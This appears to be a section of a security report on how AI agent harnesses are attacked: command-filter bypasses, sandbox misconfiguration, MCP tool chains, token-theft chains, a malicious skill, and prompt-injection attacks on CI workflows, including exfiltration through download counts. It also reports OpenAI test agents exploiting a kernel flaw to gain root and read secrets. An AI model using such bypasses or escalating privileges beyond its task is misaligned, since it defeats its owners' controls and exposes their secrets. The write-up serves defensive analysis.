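In both layers, developers checked the data's form instead of checking authority. A form check cannot establish where data came from or what its sender may do, though it can still prevent some attacks. GCVE lists a later LangGraph flaw, published in August 2026 and fixed in version 1.3.1, that could leak one customer's checkpoints to another. Applications were safe if they accepted only text identifiers issued by the server.

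A program can check the origin of its saved state by signing it. It computes a code from the data and a secret key, stores the code with the data, and verifies the code before loading the data. Signing would have stopped the LangGraph chain at the decoding step, because the attacker could not have signed the invented checkpoint without the key. The LangChain attack would still have worked, because the framework itself saved the attacker's data and would have signed it.

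Signing would also not fully fix the LangGraph query flaw. An attacker could still rewrite the query to return another user's genuine checkpoint, and its signature would be valid. To prevent that, the server has to check whether the requester may read the checkpoint, just as the server behind send_report has to check whether its caller may see customer 4071's report.

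## When do command filters and sandboxes fail to stop the last step?

An attacker who has changed a settings file, stolen a token or slipped a harmful value past a schema usually still needs the agent to run a command. Both routes in the invented example shared this step. Real agents have several controls on it, but each relies on an assumption that can be false.

### The controls at the execution layer

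An allowlist names the commands that may run without a person's approval, and a denylist names commands or options that the harness should refuse. Path limits confine a tool to certain folders. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine's files and network. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these restrictions and controls what every process may do.

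| Control | What it limits | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Command list | Which programs run without approval | The harness and the shell interpreting a command in the same way |
| Path limit | Which folders a tool can use | The path leading to the same place when the tool uses it as when the software checked it |
| Container | Which files and networks a command can reach | Settings that come from someone trustworthy |
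| Kernel | What any process can do | The absence of exploitable flaws |

Of the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues assign 77 to the command filter and 39 to the container. OpenClaw had quickly become popular and attracted many security researchers, so these numbers do not show that it is less secure than agents that have been examined less closely.

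### When the shell reads a command differently

OpenClaw has an allowlist mode, off by default, in which listed programs run without approval and the owner can choose to be asked about the rest. The harness analyses the text of a command to decide whether the list covers it, then typically passes that text to a shell, which interprets it by its own rules. Three flaws that OpenClaw fixed in February 2026 let attackers exploit differences between the text the harness analysed and what ran. In each case, the attacker first had to influence the agent's commands, for example through prompt injection.

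One flaw let attackers use a line break to hide a command from OpenClaw's allowlist check (CVE-2026-28460). A backslash at the end of a line makes the shell join that line to the next. Another marker makes the shell run an embedded command first and insert its output. If an attacker split this marker across two lines, OpenClaw did not detect the embedded command and found only a permitted program, such as one that prints text. The shell then rejoined the marker and ran the embedded command. OpenClaw now treats commands with this kind of line break as ones it cannot analyse, so they no longer pass the allowlist.

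Another flaw (CVE-2026-22175) involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many small tools, including a shell. The first word after its name selects the tool. When an owner chose "always allow" for a command that ran through BusyBox's shell, OpenClaw stored an approval for BusyBox itself. Any later command could then run through the same shell without further approval. For some programs that start other programs, OpenClaw already stored the inner program's name instead, but it did not do this for BusyBox or the similar Toybox.

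The last of the three involved sort, a standard tool that puts lines of text in order. One of its options names another program for sort to run to compress temporary files. GitLab's *GHSA-4gc7-qcvf-38wg* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw accepted this option without approval. OpenClaw's denylist included the option's full name, but sort also accepts a shortened name if it matches only one option. Because OpenClaw checked only for exact matches, it missed the shortened name and let the command run.

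| Flaw | What OpenClaw checked | What ran | What else the attack required | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line continuation | A permitted program with some text | A second command hidden in the text | Allowlist mode | 2026.2.22 |
| BusyBox and Toybox | An approved program | Any command, through the shell inside that program | An earlier "always allow" for a command of this kind | 2026.2.23 |
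| Abbreviated options | An option that was not on the denylist | A program named by the blocked option | Sort added by hand to a list of safe tools | 2026.2.23 |

These details come from OpenClaw's advisories, as reproduced in cvelogic's *OpenClaw's system.run allowlist bypass via shell line-continuation command substitution* (2026), Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-22175* and OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026).

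Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a second flaw (CVE-2026-43530) that let BusyBox and Toybox obscure what an approval covered even after the first BusyBox fix. It affected versions from 2026.2.23, which contained that fix, until 2026.4.12. OpenClaw now does not tie an approval to either program when it cannot determine what will run.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three February flaws to the assumption that the text of a command is enough to identify what it will do. They recommend a filter that interprets commands as the shell would. This would help with line breaks, but BusyBox selects which tool to run and sort parses its own options, both independently of the shell. A complete filter would need to account for how every program on its list interprets its arguments.

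The alternative is to change how the command runs so that it matches what the filter checked. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026) describes a related flaw in which OpenClaw checked the words of a command before the shell expanded wildcards and variables. Text tools meant to process only the data passed to them could therefore open private files. OpenClaw's documentation now says that the words in such commands run as literal text and that the filter rejects unknown options and ambiguous abbreviations. For programs that interpret code, OpenClaw denies a command that needs approval if it cannot identify the one file that would run, "instead of claiming semantic coverage it does not have". The documentation recommends running such programs in a sandbox.

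Path limits can fail for a similar reason. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a path containing one can appear to stay inside a permitted folder while leading out of it. Suwansathit and colleagues found eight OpenClaw advisories about paths that escaped their limits, and attribute the escapes to the software checking paths before it followed such links.

### Is a command filter a security boundary?

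OpenClaw's maintainers rated another filter bypass as medium severity, partly because they regard command lists as safety controls for the owner. According to OSV's *GHSA-48wf-g7cp-gr3m*, OpenClaw is designed to trust anyone who has logged in to its control service as an operator, so the flaw did not let a stranger past a login. That reasoning does not cover prompt injection, and the advisory acknowledges that untrusted content could trigger unintended commands through the flaw.

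The maintainers' ratings are also hard to compare. The flaw involving abbreviated options scored 8.8, although it required a setting that is off by default. The medium-rated bypass scored 5.3, but under a newer version of the scoring system. An owner deciding how much to rely on the filter would learn more from each flaw's preconditions than from its score.

### When an attacker can choose the sandbox's settings

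OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a Docker container. The owner's settings determine which folders on the host appear inside the container, whether it shares the host's network, and whether certain kernel restrictions apply. Up to version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw passed these settings to Docker without checking whether they were safe.

The most dangerous possibility was to give the container access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker instructions. A process inside the container could then use the socket to start a second container with access to the host's files. This would let an attacker take control of the host without exploiting any flaw in Docker.

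According to OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026), the attacker had to influence the container's settings, or the owner had to paste in settings from an untrusted source. Suwansathit and colleagues add that an attacker could influence the settings through a malicious plugin, an altered settings file or an agent session with permission to change them. In the last case, the program inside the sandbox could help choose its own restrictions. Claude Code had a similar flaw, described earlier, in which code in the sandbox could create a missing settings file.

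OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.15. It now refuses to share Docker's control socket or certain system folders, including through a parent folder or a symbolic link. It also rejects settings that share the host's network or turn off the kernel restrictions, and its security audit warns about dangerous values. The change added 691 lines of code and removed six, which Suwansathit and colleagues take as a sign that the original isolation came from Docker's defaults and that almost nothing in OpenClaw enforced it.

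The new checks examine the settings' values but not who chose them. The blocked folders that Suwansathit and colleagues list do not include ordinary users' home folders, presumably because agents often need project files kept there. An attacker who could still change the settings might therefore be able to expose private documents or keys, even though the route through Docker's control socket is closed.

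### How two file tools can run a command

An attacker may not need to get a command past a filter if one tool can write a file that another program treats as instructions. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* (January 2026) describes such an attack using Anthropic's official Git and Filesystem MCP servers. The first lets an agent work with repositories, and the second lets it read and write files. The attacker needed only a prompt injection in something the agent would read, such as a README or a web page.

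Cyata found three flaws in the Git server.

| Flaw | Trust decision that failed | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | The tool that creates repositories accepted any folder | The agent could turn any folder within the server's reach into a repository | Tool removed in version 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server did not enforce the owner's limit to one repository | The agent could use other repositories on the machine | Path check added in version 2025.12.18 |
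| CVE-2025-68144 | Two tools passed values from the model to Git without checking whether Git would read them as options | The agent could overwrite files, usually with nothing | Checks added in version 2025.12.18 |

The first two flaws in the table let an attacker turn a folder of private keys into a repository and have Git read its contents into the model's context. The attacker would still need a way to send the keys out. Cyata also needed a way to write files before it could run a command.

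When someone stages a file in Git, marking it for inclusion in the next saved version, Git can pass the file through a helper program specified in the repository's own settings. In Cyata's attack, the agent used the Git server to create a repository in a folder where the Filesystem server could write. It then used the Filesystem server to write settings that specified a malicious helper. When the agent used the Git server to stage a file, Git ran the helper.

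Neither server could do this alone. The Git server could create repositories and stage files but had no tool for writing the necessary settings. One of its flaws let the attacker overwrite a file, but not choose useful contents for it. The Filesystem server could write the settings but could not make Git act on them. Cyata notes that an editor's built-in file tool could have replaced the Filesystem server, and that some editors have since restricted such tools.

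A filter on shell commands would probably have missed the attack, because the agent only asked to create a repository, write files and stage one of them, and Git started the helper itself. The attack resembles the earlier ones on harness settings, except that the program that trusted the file was outside the harness.

Cyata reported the missing path checks and the way to read private files on June 24, 2025. The next day, the report was marked as informative, meaning it did not require a fix. On July 6, Cyata sent a second report covering the overwriting flaw and the way to run a command. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24 and accepted it on September 10. The three CVE numbers followed on December 17. NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* says Anthropic removed the creation tool because the server was only meant to work with existing repositories. According to GitLab, the new path check follows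 symbolic links before comparing the requested folder with the permitted one.

Cyata's chief executive told The Hacker News that the flaws "work out of the box". This is true of the flaws in the Git server, but running a command also required a second tool that could write files. Many developers had such a tool.

The fixes also leave the helper feature in place, since it is a normal part of Git. A similar attack might still work if the Filesystem server can change the settings of a repository that the Git server may use. Cyata recommends that owners review which servers they run together. Making a repository's settings read-only to the agent would address the problem more directly.

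### When the agent breaks out by itself

Linux containers share the host's kernel, so a process that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to take over the host even if the container is configured correctly. OpenAI reported such a case on its own systems in August 2026.

The previous month, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated environments and turned off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On July 19, agents found a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw in the machine running their environment. They exploited it to gain root access (full administrative control) and then moved to connected systems.

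According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used a series of exploits to become administrators of an entire research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security-monitoring tool.

Unlike in the other cases in this section, no outsider was directing these agents when they gained authority that OpenAI had not meant to grant them. OpenAI describes their behaviour as a by-product of trying to solve the test tasks. Some of these tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Keeping hostile text away from a model would not necessarily prevent this kind of escalation, because an agent can escalate its privileges to complete its assigned task.

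The incident does not show how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. In later experiments, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold. The experiments measured how often models attempted attacks, so they provide little evidence about whether a sandbox would withstand one.

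Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, reports that CISA has added the flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. OpenAI reinstalled the compromised machines it had identified and began rebuilding the cluster. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes control of that kernel still has to break through the software separating the virtual machine from the host.

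### What imperfect controls still prevent

Without a command filter, an injected instruction to run a malicious program could succeed directly. With OpenClaw's filter, an attacker had to write the command in an unusual way, and sometimes also needed an earlier approval or a non-default setting. File permissions also limited the options in the Git attack. Cyata first considered using Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, but hooks need execute permission, and the Filesystem server could not grant it. The researchers had to look for another feature that worked without it.

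Some controls also held in the OpenAI incident, at least for a time. On July 9, an agent gained root access in the virtual machine around its test sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out only after exploiting the internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Another agent obtained temporary credentials for a server at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The credentials let it read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for stored secrets and for information about the wider cluster.

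Sandboxes can also make human approval more useful. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, people who see too many approval requests may stop reading them carefully. If safe commands can run in a sandbox without approval, people see fewer requests and may pay more attention to each one. The documentation also says that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent with an open network connection could send out whatever it can read.

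OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes its container as "not a perfect security boundary" but one that materially limits what a misbehaving model can reach. Several such limits protect less when one flaw can defeat more than one of them. Code inside OpenAI's sandbox could reach a package service that had its own internet access, so compromising that service provided a way around the network controls. OpenAI is now isolating, restricting or replacing such services, and adding a second layer of network controls that does not depend on the sandbox.

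## What did a complete chain look like in OpenClaw?

Most of the OpenClaw flaws described so far affected one component, such as the command filter or the container. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University also traced an attack across several components, from one argument in a tool call to a command on the host. The attack closely resembles Route A in the invented example, which also used a leaked token to change the approval policy.

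### The gateway, the agent runtime and the host process

According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026, it had about 388,000 GitHub stars.

OpenClaw's gateway relays messages between chat adapters, control pages and other programs. These connect to it mostly over WebSocket, which keeps a connection open so that both ends can send messages at any time. The gateway also checks the programs' credentials and keeps a queue of commands awaiting approval.

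The agent runtime queries the model and carries out some of its tool calls itself, such as file reads. It sends the gateway any commands meant for the host, and the gateway forwards them to the host process, a privileged program on the user's machine. The host process checks each command against the allowlist, looks up any stored approval and runs the command, either in a container or directly on the machine.

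OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each gateway. A gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other, and anyone with valid credentials is a trusted operator. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, because everyone who can message an agent shares the authority of its tools. The document also tells owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage this could do.

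The agent runtime could therefore become a confused deputy, because it connects to the gateway with an operator's credentials but takes instructions from a model that the owner should not fully trust.

### From a tool argument to a command

| Step | Authority before | Assumption that failed | Authority after | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool argument names the gateway to contact | Influence over a tool call | Only trusted callers set this address | Control over where OpenClaw connects | OpenClaw accepts only the local gateway or the remote one in the owner's settings |
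| The client sends its token to that address | Control over where OpenClaw connects | The program at that address is the owner's gateway | A copy of the token | The same address check |
| The token admits its holder as an operator | A copy of the token | Only operators have the token | Operator access to the gateway | None, since this is the intended design |
| The operator rewrites the approval policy | Operator access | Anyone who may run commands may also change the rules for running them | An allowlist that includes the attacker's program | The gateway no longer relays policy changes to the host process |
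| A command runs on the host | The altered allowlist | The owner chose every entry on the list | A command with the host process's privileges | None of its own |

The address check was missing both from the tool that agents use to contact the gateway and from the code that sends outgoing messages. These gaps look more like two ways of taking the same step than the successive stages that Suwansathit and colleagues present. The client sends its token while setting up the connection, so the attacker's server only has to receive it.

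The policy step worked because the gateway kept one list of system commands that it would relay to the host process. The list included commands for running a program and for reading and changing the approval policy. An operator could therefore use the same route to run a command and to remove the need for approval.

Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed the chain by comparing the code before and after the fixes, but do not report running it from start to finish. The project's own advisories only partly support the chain. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), which covers the address flaw, says OpenClaw could connect to unintended addresses, which might let someone probe a private network. It does not mention a leaked token. The flaw has a severity score of 7.6, and version 2026.2.14 fixed it.

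For the policy step, the paper cites an advisory that describes a different flaw. According to GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026), an operator could mark a command as already approved by adding fields to a request, and the host process accepted them (CVE-2026-28466). This flaw is rated Critical, but Suwansathit and colleagues describe the chain's components as moderate or high in severity. The mismatch does not refute the chain, because the paper prints the vulnerable code for the policy step, but no advisory describes the whole chain.

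A stolen token is also useful only to someone who can reach the gateway, a condition the paper does not discuss. Most people run OpenClaw on localhost, where a stranger cannot connect from the internet even with a valid token, as the security company depthfirst points out. But *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet.

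### What "unauthenticated" means here

Suwansathit and colleagues call the result unauthenticated remote code execution. The attacker starts without an account, password or token, but must still influence a tool call, for example by planting text in a web page that the agent reads.

The advisory for the address flaw calls it "not a drive-by issue for arbitrary internet users" because usually only operators and trusted automation can make the relevant tool calls, but this reasoning does not account for prompt injection.

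On many installations, an attacker who can influence tool calls may not need the chain. According to OpenClaw's trust model, host commands run without approval prompts by default, so an attacker could inject an instruction to run a harmful command directly. The policy step matters to owners who have turned on approvals. Even without approvals, a stolen token is useful to an attacker, who can keep using it without having to manipulate the model each time.

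### A working attack through the browser

A related attack has better evidence and needed no prompt injection. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) describes an exploit that took over a victim's computer after a single visit to a malicious web page.

OpenClaw's control page, which runs in the owner's browser, also accepted a gateway address from outside, through the link that opened the page. It saved the address, immediately connected to it and sent the owner's token. A malicious website could open the control page with such a link and collect the token.

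depthfirst used the victim's browser to reach a gateway on localhost. Browsers allow a web page to open a WebSocket connection to another site and rely on the server to check the Origin header, but OpenClaw's gateway did not check it. The malicious page could therefore connect to the gateway from the victim's machine and present the stolen token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory, confirms that listening only on localhost did not prevent the attack.

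The token carried administrative rights, which the attacker used to turn off approval prompts, move command execution from the container to the host, and run a command. The attacker did not need to break the sandbox, because an operator could switch it off.

The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8 and reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed it on January 30, 2026. The control page now requires the user to confirm before it connects to a new gateway. This stops the silent leak, but a user who confirms without reading the address could presumably still send the token to an attacker.

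### Would a single fix have broken the chain?

The chain in the paper has only one route, so removing any step would break it. The address check is the better of the two fixes because it keeps the token from reaching the attacker. If OpenClaw had fixed only the policy step, the attacker would still have had operator access, including access to the owner's conversations.

Other flaws could take the place of some steps, however.

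| Flaw | What it gave the attacker | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| The control page accepted a gateway address from a link | The token | 2026.1.29 |
| A tool call could name the gateway | The token | 2026.2.14 |
| An operator could change the approval policy through the host process | A command on the host | February 2026 |
| An operator could mark a command as already approved | A command on the host | 2026.2.14 |

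Before January 30, an attacker who could reach the gateway could combine either way of getting the token with either way of running a command. That makes four chains, and all of them require the gateway to accept the token. OpenClaw cannot remove that step because owners need it too, but it could make a copied token less useful, for instance by tying it to one device. The fix for forged approvals similarly links each approval to the device that requested it.

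Incomplete information about fixes can also leave a chain exploitable. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a March notice from Western Australia's government security centre, lists the forged-approval flaw among those affecting versions before 2026.1.29, but updating only to that version would not have fixed it. The centre had received no reports of exploitation on the state government's networks.

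Suwansathit and colleagues call the problem structural because each component made its own trust decision and no single check covered the whole path from tool call to shell. OpenClaw's handling of the gateway address supports this view. OpenClaw corrected the control page in January, but agents could still supply their own gateway address until mid-February.

A later flaw supports the same conclusion. OpenClaw kept a manually updated list of settings that the model must not change through the gateway tool. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, OpenClaw added new settings faster than it updated the list. A manipulated model with access to this tool, which OpenClaw reserves for owners, could therefore change how commands ran or where credentials went, without first stealing a token. CraftedSignal, a security feed, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-45006, fixed in version 2026.4.23.

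The paper proposes a common check between components, with every request carrying a record of its origin. OpenClaw could then refuse an agent's request to change the approval policy while accepting the same request from the owner. This would probably have stopped the gateway chain at the start, when the agent supplied a new address. It might not have stopped the later steps, because an attacker with the token connects as an operator and would be recorded as one.

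### A skill that persuaded the user

In another case, the attacker's program ran without passing through OpenClaw's command filter. A skill called yahoofinance appeared on ClawHub, the public registry where OpenClaw users share skills. It offered stock-market data, but its instruction file required users to install a separate utility first. The file gave Windows users a program to download and Mac users a command to run, and both led to malware.

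OpenClaw loaded this file into the model's context without distinguishing it from the owner's own instructions. The agent could then pass on the installation steps as its own advice, and a user who followed them would run the attacker's program under their own account. A better command filter would not have prevented this, because the user would be running the program rather than the agent.

Scanning the skill for malware would not have helped much either, because the harmful code was on other sites and partly encrypted. Suwansathit and colleagues' description shows that only the persuasion happened in the model's context, although they write that the malicious program ran "entirely within the LLM context". They do not report how many people installed the skill or followed its instructions.

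They recommend that ClawHub review skills before publication, that OpenClaw verify a signature for each skill, and that each instruction the model receives carry a label showing who wrote it. A signature would not have stopped this skill, because it would only have confirmed that the user had received what the registry published. Review is more promising, though it also produces errors. In a blog post, OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, wrote that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. OpenClaw has since added a security tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent to its review of uploaded skills and plugins.

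### Six stages of an attack

Suwansathit and colleagues divide attacks on personal agents into six stages. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They add a sixth, context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model treats as true or as its task. The three attacks fit these stages differently.

| Stage | Gateway chain | Browser attack | Finance skill |
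|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The agent reads the attacker's text | The user visits a malicious page | The user installs the skill |
| Context manipulation | The model follows the text | Not needed | The model treats the skill's text as the owner's |
| Execution | The model makes a tool call with the attacker's address | Not needed | The agent passes on the installation steps |
| Credential access | The token leaks | The token leaks | Not needed |
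| Privilege escalation | The attacker rewrites the approval policy | The attacker turns off approvals and the container | Not needed |
| Impact | A command runs on the host | A command runs on the host | The user runs the attacker's program |

The model helps identify which control should have acted at each point. In the gateway chain, the command filter could not counter the manipulation of the language model because the filter received an ordinary request from an authorized component. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the same limitation applies to any system with a language model between input and execution.

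They also write that context manipulation has no equivalent in conventional attacks, though deceiving an employee who has the right permissions seems fairly close. The browser attack did not involve the model, so a tester who looked only for prompt injection would have missed it.

### What 470 advisories can show

The gateway chain is one result of the paper's analysis of all 470 advisories up to mid-April 2026.

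| Where the flaw was | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated Critical and 47 High. This is plausible because it handles credentials for all the other components, and it suggests that the chain did not pass through such a weak point by chance. The number of message-channel flaws partly reflects OpenClaw's 15 chat adapters, each with its own checks.

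But the ranking depends on the date of the count. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, command policy was the largest group, at 24.2%. By April its count had risen from 46 to 77, but its share had fallen by a third because researchers had found many more flaws in other groups.

The totals also depend on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, and 247 came after that. AISLE, a security company, used an automated system to find 15 of the first 73 in a couple of weeks.

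Many reports never became advisories. Steinberger counts 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 that claimed critical severity. Steinberger has a stake in the project's reputation, and the maintainers judge reports by their own trust model, so the rejections are not an independent assessment of the reports' quality. Even so, the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of real flaws.

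The trust model particularly affects the low count for the model's context, because OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection that do not also bypass its policy, login or sandbox. The count of eleven advisories therefore does not mean that prompt injection is rare or difficult in OpenClaw.

The same approach can hide parts of a chain. Steinberger includes "if I already have the token I can do bad things" among his examples of worthless reports. This is a fair complaint about one report, because an operator is supposed to have that power. But in the gateway chain and the browser attack, the attacker got the token through another flaw.

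All this evidence comes from one project that grew unusually fast. The evidence shows that separate trust decisions can combine into a full attack, but not how often that happens in other agents.

### OpenClaw's later security record

Steinberger reports that since the first wave of advisories, the maintainers have moved functions from the core into plugins, which leaves less code for an attacker to reach in a basic installation. He says they also now test complete agent tasks on every proposed code change and require a second person to approve each release.

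New flaws kept appearing. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists one that let OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.22 load untrusted plugins from a project folder during setup. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 introduced a new sandbox for untrusted code in August but left it off by default. The same version keeps passwords and keys in a protected store but does not encrypt them.

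In September, the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit under a programme run by OpenAI, where Steinberger also leads a team. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, 2 rated High, 16 Medium and 6 Low. OpenClaw fixed all those that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The audit found no Critical flaws, which is encouraging, but its results are not directly comparable with months of public reports because it had its own methods and scope.

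The flaws were of familiar types. In some cases OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on another, or lost track of permissions when an agent's request passed through several steps. Some long-running tasks kept access after the owner had withdrawn it.

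## How does authority pass between workflow stages and between agents?

Automated workflows can lose track of permissions much as OpenClaw did. One stage decides that a command or file is safe, and a later stage relies on that decision for a purpose the decision didn't cover.

Software teams use continuous integration (CI), which runs jobs automatically when someone changes a project or opens an issue. Some of these jobs now start a coding agent to review the change or sort the issue. The agent runs on a temporary machine called a runner, which often holds secrets, such as a token for changing the repository. Nobody is present to approve each tool call, so the workflow has to allow some in advance. On a public project, anyone can give the agent text to read by opening an issue.

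Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked workflows of this kind at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and presented the results at Black Hat USA in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository in the default configuration, so the vendors could not blame a customer's mistake. The vendors have since patched all the flaws.

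### Three rounds of patches at Anthropic

Claude Code Action runs Claude Code in GitHub's CI service. In one mode, a person mentions the agent in an issue, and Anthropic's defaults determine which tools it can use. These defaults allowed file edits and a few Git commands, including `git push`. The harness ran 23 checks on each command, mostly for characters and patterns that could make a shell run extra commands.

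Git's push command has an option that names a program for the receiving end to run. If the destination is the same machine, Git runs that program locally. Meged's command used this option and contained nothing the checks looked for, so the harness allowed it. The program could then send out every secret available to the workflow. OpenClaw had much the same flaw in how it handled the sort command, whose options can also start another program.

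Anthropic responded by removing most shell commands from the workflow's defaults. Claude Code itself still automatically approved more than 40 commands because they only read data. A shorter list confined some of them to the project folder, but it omitted a command that prints a file's lines in reverse order. The agent could use that command to read any file on the runner, including one that held the job's secrets.

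Meged could get the secrets out because the workflow copied every tool result into a public summary of the job. Approving a command that only reads files is reasonable if the result stays private, but here the next stage published it. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says that neither the approval nor the publication is wrong alone.

Anthropic had first replied that the limit on reading files was never meant as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in hearing of a way to steal data. After Meged demonstrated one, Anthropic closed the public output, but the agent could still read the files.

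In the last round, Meged used Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which required approval except for about 98 sites that programmers often need. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see its download count. Meged created 64 repositories there, one for each character a secret might contain, and made the agent fetch the repository matching each character of the secret in turn. Meged could then read the secret from the download counts, although the agent never contacted a server that Meged controlled.

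### A restriction that Google's agent did not apply

Google used Gemini CLI to sort new issues in the agent's own public repository. The workflow ran in a mode that approves every tool call, but an operator could add an allowlist of commands. Google recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that read text from strangers.

According to Google's advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI ignored the details of this list of permitted commands when automatic approval was on. If an operator permitted only a command that prints text, the agent could still run any command. Meged gave a different explanation at Black Hat, saying that when the harness registered a command, it checked only that the command was present and its path existed, and that nothing limited what ran later. In both accounts, the operator's restriction had no effect when the command ran.

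Google had also tried to keep the GitHub token and the Gemini key from the agent by running it in a separate process without them. But the agent's process could read both from the parent process, which still had them. An attacker could therefore open one issue, steal the token, and change a repository with more than 100,000 stars, from which many people install software.

The advisory also covers a flaw that made Gemini CLI automatically trust the project folder when running unattended, so a stranger's proposed change could include settings that ran commands on the CI machine. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* adds that these commands could run before the sandbox started. It reports no confirmed widespread exploitation at disclosure.

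The advisory has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. Gemini CLI 0.39.1 applies the allowlist even when automatic approval is on, and requires a folder to be explicitly trusted before loading its settings. Workflows normally receive the new version automatically, but operators who pinned an older version need to update it themselves.

### Instructions left by an earlier stage at OpenAI

OpenAI's workflow for handling duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first stage read and classified the issue. Because a stranger had written the issue, OpenAI tried to give this stage no power to act. An ordinary program then checked the classification, and the second stage, which had a GitHub token, applied a label to the issue.

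The first stage could still leave files in the shared folder. Meged's injected text made it write an AGENTS.md file, which Codex loads as standing instructions. The classification itself was acceptable, so it passed the check. The second stage then loaded the attacker's instructions and could follow them using its own token.

In Li and colleagues' terms, the text of the issue had moved into a source with a higher role. The program between the stages could not prevent this because it checked only the answer the first stage was supposed to produce, not everything that stage had changed.

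OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository and made the sandbox read-only. It also added AGENTS.md to the sandbox's list of protected files, which already included Git hooks.

### Checking again at the point of use

Meged wants harnesses to check trust again at the point of use, the moment a value or permission takes effect, because a label such as "read-only" describes a command but not what will happen to its output. This resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on remembered permission checks.

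An earlier decision can become wrong when what it covered changes. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Codex loads later changes to a trusted project's settings without asking the user again. Codex already computes a fingerprint of those settings, a short value that changes when they do. Mindgard suggests withdrawing trust whenever the fingerprint changes.

A decision can also become wrong when only the purpose changes. The command that read files at Anthropic ran in the harness exactly as intended, but the workflow published the result. A second check before publication would need to cover who could see the summary and whether it contained secrets, because comparing fingerprints would not detect a change in purpose.

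Google fixed its allowlist by checking at the point of use. OpenAI could similarly have made the second stage reject any instruction file that an earlier stage had written. Leaks through download counts are harder to stop because each fetch goes to an approved site and contains no secret text. The choice of page encodes the secret, so a check would have to consider what the agent had read beforehand.

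Hegelich and colleagues found a similar limitation in a small test of multi-step attacks. An idealized policy that compared each action with the task, but kept no record of earlier actions, missed 4 of the 12 attacks. A later check is therefore not enough if it still covers only one action.

This also helps explain why Anthropic's patches moved the weakness. The second and third attacks each needed a way to read secrets and a way to send them out. Anthropic stopped secrets from leaving through the public summary, but the agent could still read files, so Meged only had to find another way to send the secrets out. Stopping the agent from reading files outside the project would have blocked both attacks, unless the agent had some other way to get the secrets.

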